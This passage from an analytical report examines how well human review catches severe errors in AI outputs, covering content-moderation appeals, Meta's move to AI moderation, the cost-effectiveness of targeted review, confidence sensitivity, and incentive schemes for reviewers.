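People who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all decisions that were wrong is probably below 30%. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 2,900 appeals. If it decides all of them correctly, it reverses 1,000, or 34%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong.

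Agarwal and colleagues argue that appeals can set a minimum for the error rate but can't be used to estimate the rate itself. If a platform reverses R of its D removals because they broke no rule, at least R/D of the removals were wrong by its own standards. This minimum holds no matter who appeals, though it will be far below the true rate if few people do. In the example, the minimum is 1% and the true rate is 5%.

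The minimum error rate can show that a platform has missed its own target. In one illustration, a platform aims to get no more than 3% of a million removals wrong but reverses 47,000, or 4.7%. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence, but unless these make up more than 36.2% of the reversals, the platform must have missed its target.

User reports set a similar limit on recall. If the platform made T correct removals and later removed another C posts because users reported them, its recall was at most T / (T + C). With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed reports, recall can't be above 87.7%, even if every removal was correct.

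Agarwal and colleagues stress that passing these checks proves nothing. A platform could pass by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. The law doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance or define "accuracy", so a platform may define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. The paper is purely theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues work for one of the companies that such checks would test.

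Agarwal and colleagues would run the checks separately for each policy area, so a platform could set a much stricter target for account suspensions than for removed comments. But the reversals would have to come from genuine reviews, and outside reviewers can rarely check suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent it the content it needed in fewer than 150. It decided for the platform in about two thirds of those cases. When platforms sent nothing, it usually ruled for the user by default, so those rulings don't show that the platform was wrong.

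Appeals are weaker still as evidence about dangerous content that stays up. Someone who loses a post or an account knows about it and has a reason to complain. If a platform leaves up a post that recruits for a terrorist group, the people who see it may be the ones who want it there, in which case nobody will appeal and the platform will record no error.

Appeals Centre Europe partly fills this gap, because it also hears complaints about content that platforms refused to remove. It disagreed with the platform in 63% of the more than 2,100 such cases it reviewed, compared with 52% of nearly 600 removals. The figure for reported hate speech was 70%. Many of the cases came from organisations that look for hate speech, including digiQ, a Slovak group whose complaints succeeded 84% of the time. Most of the Slovak posts had escaped the automatic filters or never gone through them. The cases show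 that platforms can miss clear violations even after someone reports them, but the percentages don't measure how much hate speech platforms miss overall, because these organisations choose which posts to submit.

### When people disagree about the rules

People may not agree on whether a post is satire or hate speech. *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for volunteer moderators, notes that moderators of the same community disagree at "modest, but concerning rates". Usually only one moderator reviews each case, so the disagreement stays hidden. The tool predicts which cases would divide the moderators and sends those to a panel.

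Even if moderators agree on what a rule means, people may disagree about whether the rule is right. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law, according to the European Commission. A platform that bans a lawful political opinion and removes every post expressing it has made no errors by its own standard. If it later drops the ban, the same removals would count as errors, with no change in the quality of its moderation.

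Appeals Centre Europe judges decisions by the platforms' own policies but often reaches a different answer. Its rulings are not binding. It issued more than 1,000 on complaints from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In the other cases, the platform rejected the ruling or didn't respond. Many decisions that an outside expert would call severe errors may therefore be recorded as correct in the platform's own data.

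An evaluator has to choose a standard before the study, such as the law, the platform's policy or the judgement of an independent panel. Reporting disputed cases separately also helps. Suppose a panel suspects severe errors in 100 of an AI's decisions and, after discussion, agrees that 60 are severe errors but remains divided on the other 40. If moderators reverse 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, the rescue rate is 75% for the clear cases and 55% for all 100. Such a large gap would show that the result depends partly on whose reading of the rules one accepts.

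### Meta's move from people to AI

Meta has gone from using AI alongside human reviewers to replacing many of them. In May 2025 it said that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators.

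By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report that heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises. Meta was aiming for more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also reports.

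Meta (2026) published several results from early tests with its March announcement. The new systems:

- caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes
- stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught
- helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%
- reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%

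Some of these results are about serious harm, and the scam results are evidence that AI can catch things people miss. But Meta didn't publish how many serious violations people caught and the AI missed. It also didn't say how many cases were in each test, explain what counted as a mistake, or separate severe mistakes from minor ones.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a more recent claim by Meta, made to the Guardian in November 2026, that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes "on average" than people and find 10% more violations. An average like this can hide an increase in severe mistakes. Suppose people make 1,000 mistakes, 20 of them severe, and the AI makes 870, 60 of them severe. The AI would then make 13% fewer mistakes but three times as many severe ones. Nothing Meta has published suggests that this is happening or rules it out.

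Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly removes posts. They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Insiders had earlier told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the AI's performance, which Meta denied. The employees see cases that outsiders don't, but their accounts can't show whether severe errors have become more common, and some of them may fear for their jobs.

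Meta says that people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. This makes sense if most severe errors occur in those categories. It won't help when the AI classifies a threat as harmless, because no reviewer will see it. Appeals may also become a weaker check on the AI. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned to miss the same things the reviewers miss.

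No study or company figure covered here measures how many of a moderation AI's severe errors people correct, or how many severe errors they introduce. The published comparisons test people against AI, assume perfect moderators or count only the mistakes that someone reported. Platforms could measure the corrections fairly cheaply, since they can store both the AI's decision and the moderator's. An independent panel could then grade a sample of both, with extra cases from account suspensions and from posts about violence that the AI left up. To test how moderators handle the rarest dangers, a platform could plant old posts that it has already confirmed as severe violations, though each one would expose a moderator to more disturbing material.

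## Deciding whether to keep, drop or target review

Review is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it costs and no cheaper method would prevent as much. For severe errors, a useful summary is the cost of preventing one:

cost per severe error prevented = (number of reviews × cost of a review) / (rescues − introduced errors)

In 10,000 reviews, B rescues 60 drafts and introduces no severe errors, so it prevents one severe error per 167 reviews. C also rescues 60 drafts but spoils 20, so it prevents a net 40, or one per 250 reviews. At $2 a review, each severe error prevented costs about $333 with B and $500 with C.

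The cost estimate is imprecise because its denominator is a small count. If a study of 3,600 drafts found 22 rescues and seven introduced errors for C, the estimate would be $480, with a 95% confidence interval from about $280 to $1,600. If the data are consistent with review preventing no severe errors, the interval has no upper limit.

The formula also leaves out small improvements. A prevents no severe errors, so its cost per severe error prevented is undefined. But A removes 9,900 points of ordinary loss for $20,000, which is worth paying if removing a point is worth more than about $2.

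### Comparing the cost with the harm and the alternatives

If a severe error does $1,000 of harm on average, B prevents $60,000 of harm at a cost of $20,000. The estimate of harm per error should include harm to everyone the output affects. A hospital that counted only its own legal costs, at $400 per error, would keep B and drop C, even if patients' losses were large enough to justify keeping both.

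The next comparison is with the best alternative to hiring B. Suppose a second model can check the drafts for five cents each and prevent 45 severe errors, at a total cost of $500, or $11 per error. Hiring B instead would prevent 15 more errors for another $19,500, or $1,300 each. B's average cost of $333 per error understates the cost of preventing those additional errors.

The organisation could also use both the model and B. If they catch errors independently, B will rescue 33 (60%) of the 55 drafts the model missed, at about $606 per rescue. If the model catches only errors that B would have caught anyway, B will add 15 rescues at $1,333 each.

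A better first model may be cheaper still. If it costs 50 cents more per draft and halves the number of severe errors, it prevents 50 of them at $100 each. B would then rescue 30 of the remaining 50, at $667 each.

### Sending people only the risky drafts

Targeted review means that a person sees only the drafts where a rescue is likely. Take the automatic flag from the sampling example, which marks 500 of the 10,000 drafts and catches 80 of the 100 severe errors. Suppose B and C each rescue 60% of severe errors in both groups, and C spoils 0.2% of sound drafts in both:

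| Drafts | Severe errors | Net prevented by B | B's cost for each | Net prevented by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged | 80 | 48 | $21 | 47 |
| 9,500 unflagged | 20 | 12 | $1,583 | −7 |
| All 10,000 | 100 | 60 | $333 | 40 |

B should review the unflagged drafts only if a severe error does more than $1,583 of harm. C should not review them, however much harm a severe error does, because C's review would increase the number of severe errors in them.

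The same reasoning gives a rule for a single draft. Let p be the probability that it contains a severe error, r the rescue rate, s the introduced-error rate and H the harm from a severe error. A person should review it if

H × [p × r − (1 − p) × s] > cost of a review

If H is $1,000 and a review costs $2, B should review any draft with more than a 0.33% chance of a severe error. B would therefore still review a draft that the AI rates 99.5% likely to be safe. For C, the cutoff is about 0.67%.

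### Why calibration is not enough

Many systems use the AI's own confidence as the flag. This works only if confidence is lower when the AI is wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. An AI is well calibrated if it is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. If it reports 99% for every draft and 1% contain severe errors, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which drafts to review. The 500 drafts it sends to B would contain about five severe errors, no more than a random sample.

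*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls the missing property metacognitive sensitivity and measures it with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Engineers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

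A simple example shows why sensitivity can matter more than accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 66% of the time and a person is right 55% of the time, including on the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the person's best option is to accept every answer and score 66%. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the person can accept the right answers and work out the rest alone, scoring 66% + 34% × 55%, or about 85%. With an AI that is right only 55% of the time but has perfect separation, the person would score about 80%, still above the 66% from the more accurate AI with uninformative confidence.

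Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common colour. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer.

| AI accuracy | AUC | Person before advice | Person after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
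| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people significantly more than the first three did. However, participants learned the right answer after every trial, so they could find out what the AI's confidence meant, which reviewers at work can seldom do.

For targeting review, the AUC has to measure how well the model's confidence separates drafts with severe errors from drafts without them. A model may give low confidence to drafts with misplaced commas and high confidence to drafts with an invented dose, and a good AUC for errors in general would hide this. In the oversight experiments described earlier, one model's confidence predicted which of its answers about deception were wrong no better than chance. Calibration still matters because the rule above needs an actual probability, but evaluators can correct it using graded drafts.

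### When to automate and when to hand a case over

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use one curve, V(x), to choose whether a person or the AI should decide a case. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person is right after seeing x. The person should decide the case when V(x) is higher than the AI's probability of being right, and the AI should decide it otherwise.

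To estimate the curve, they had 1,501 people check 30 factual statements each with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants were more accurate than the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the AI. When the AI put the chance at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided.

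A second experiment tested the policies that the curve recommended:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |

Targeted review beat both full automation and full review, and it cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, since the probability carries little information when the AI is uncertain.

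Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the participants' shortfall to overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Training reviewers to trust the AI more would therefore not have addressed the main problem, at least for these amateurs. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse.

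The experiment counts every mistake equally, which is a serious limitation when the concern is rare, severe errors. Automating the confident cases leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. If the severe errors are among them, targeting review can raise average accuracy without reducing severe errors. An evaluator could use the same method to estimate expected harm instead of accuracy at each level of confidence, but this would take far more data.

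### Why careful inspection gets harder to pay for

Both targeted and full review depend on people continuing to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves, because a reviewer who rarely finds anything has little reason to look, so the firm must pay more to make looking worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises this "human-AI contracting paradox".

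Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $1 and catches 60% of severe errors, and the employer pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be sound. If 1% of drafts have a severe error, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 0.6 percentage points. The bonus must then be at least

$1 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $167

for each sound output. If the AI improves and only 0.1% of drafts have a severe error, the bonus must be $1,667. The employer would pay it on nearly every draft, because nearly every draft was sound to begin with.

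*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more sophisticated accuracy-based pay rules, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy, also require payments that grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort and that the employer can't fine them. A doctor who worries about patients, or about losing a licence, has other reasons to check. Knowledge at Wharton maintains that professional norms alone won't sustain attention, but gives no measurements.

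In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) describe a second mechanism that doesn't depend on errors becoming rarer. They assume AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. The gap in effort between passable and careful work then grows, and so does the pay needed to get careful work. A firm may respond by offering a worse job that requires less care.

In theory, a firm could prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters, in which those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. But Agarwal and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Showing people the AI's probabilities reduced their effort by 9% to 11%, and their accuracy still rose. Choosing a worse AI would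 be hard to justify without testing it with the firm's own reviewers.

### Whether planted errors and bonuses help

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for correcting planted errors. If 2% of drafts contain a planted error and a careful check catches 60% of them, an $83 bonus per correction covers the $1 of effort each check takes. The employer pays about $1 per draft on average, and this doesn't rise as the AI improves.

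The bonus keeps people checking but doesn't change how rare the errors are. It would raise the cost of each of B's reviews from $2 to $3, and the cost per severe error prevented from $333 to $500. If severe errors became ten times rarer, B would prevent only six, at $5,000 each. Review could therefore cost more than it's worth even if the organisation fully solved the incentive problem.

The scheme could also encourage reviewers to introduce errors. In the model, reviewers never spoil a sound draft. But the bonus depends only on planted errors, so a real reviewer could earn more by changing anything suspicious. The employer should therefore also include drafts known to be sound and reduce the bonus when reviewers damage them.

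Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations with an assumed relationship between effort and accuracy. The evidence about real people comes mostly from visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets, even after targets became rare again. This conflicts with the evidence Chen and Howe cite that the benefit soon wears off.

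*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward. It is therefore worth trying planted errors, with feedback and a bonus for reviewers, but an organisation should measure whether this helps them catch natural errors before relying on it.

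Making corrections easier may be a simpler remedy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Cachon similarly says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve the results. In the example above, halving the effort of a careful check would halve the bonus needed. For a visit note, the software could show the relevant line of the transcript beside each dose.

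### Where the law requires oversight

An organisation may have to keep human oversight even if measurements show little benefit. The EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. The first of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

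An organisation that is legally required to keep human oversight can still use measurement to choose the form that prevents the most severe errors, and it should count the errors that reviewers introduce when making that choice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the act's focus on over-reliance may encourage providers to design systems that make people overcorrect. An overseer who overrides sound outputs may look independent while making the results worse.

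### When to measure again

A new model can change the number of severe errors, the kinds of error and the meaning of the AI's confidence, so it calls for a complete new evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking task:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
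| People decide everything, shown the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of cases worth sending to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from targeting over AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

Having people decide everything was slightly better than using the old model alone, but it would be 3.4 points worse than using the new model alone. The predictions for the new model assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to the old model's. The remaining gain from human review may also be unreliable, because when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes, 12 involved wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

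Changing the reviewers, their interface or their pay affects the rescue and introduced-error rates but not the drafts, so the evaluator can reuse graded drafts and test only the reviewers.

If the mix of cases changes, the evaluator may only need to recalculate the overall rate of severe errors. Suppose 0.5% of a clinic's routine letters and 3% of its medication letters contain severe errors. If medication letters go from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises from 0.75% to 1.25%, even though the AI is no worse at either type. The evaluator needs new data only if the rate for either type may also have changed.

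Under targeted review, nobody sees the errors that the flag misses, so the organisation should have experts continuously grade a random sample of unflagged drafts. In the example, 20 of 9,500 unflagged drafts have severe errors, so the sample must include about 1,400 drafts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### A one-page report

The table shows what a report on reviewer C could look like if graders had scored all 10,000 drafts before and after review. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

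| What to report | Reviewer C |
|---|---|
| Arms | AI alone, and AI with C; no person-alone or second-model arm |
| Severity scale | Ordinary 5, severe 100; threshold of 50 set before the study |
| Mean loss | 5.95 before, 5.57 after (a fall of 0.21 to 0.55) |
| Severe-error rate | 1.0% before, 0.6% after (0.46% to 0.77%) |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 100 before, 62 after (49 to 78) |
| Rescues | 60 of 100 (50% to 69%) |
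| Introduced errors | 20 of 9,900 (0.12% to 0.31%) |
| Net severe errors prevented | 40 (22 to 58) |
| Break-even weight against A | 252.5 (177 to 445) |
| Cost | $2 per review; $500 per severe error prevented ($350 to $890) |
| Measure again | When the model, reviewers or mix of cases changes |

According to the first row, the study can't show whether a person working alone or a second model would have done better. The intervals treat every draft as independent. Because one person did all the reviews, the intervals show how precisely the study measured C, but they can't be used to predict how another reviewer would do.
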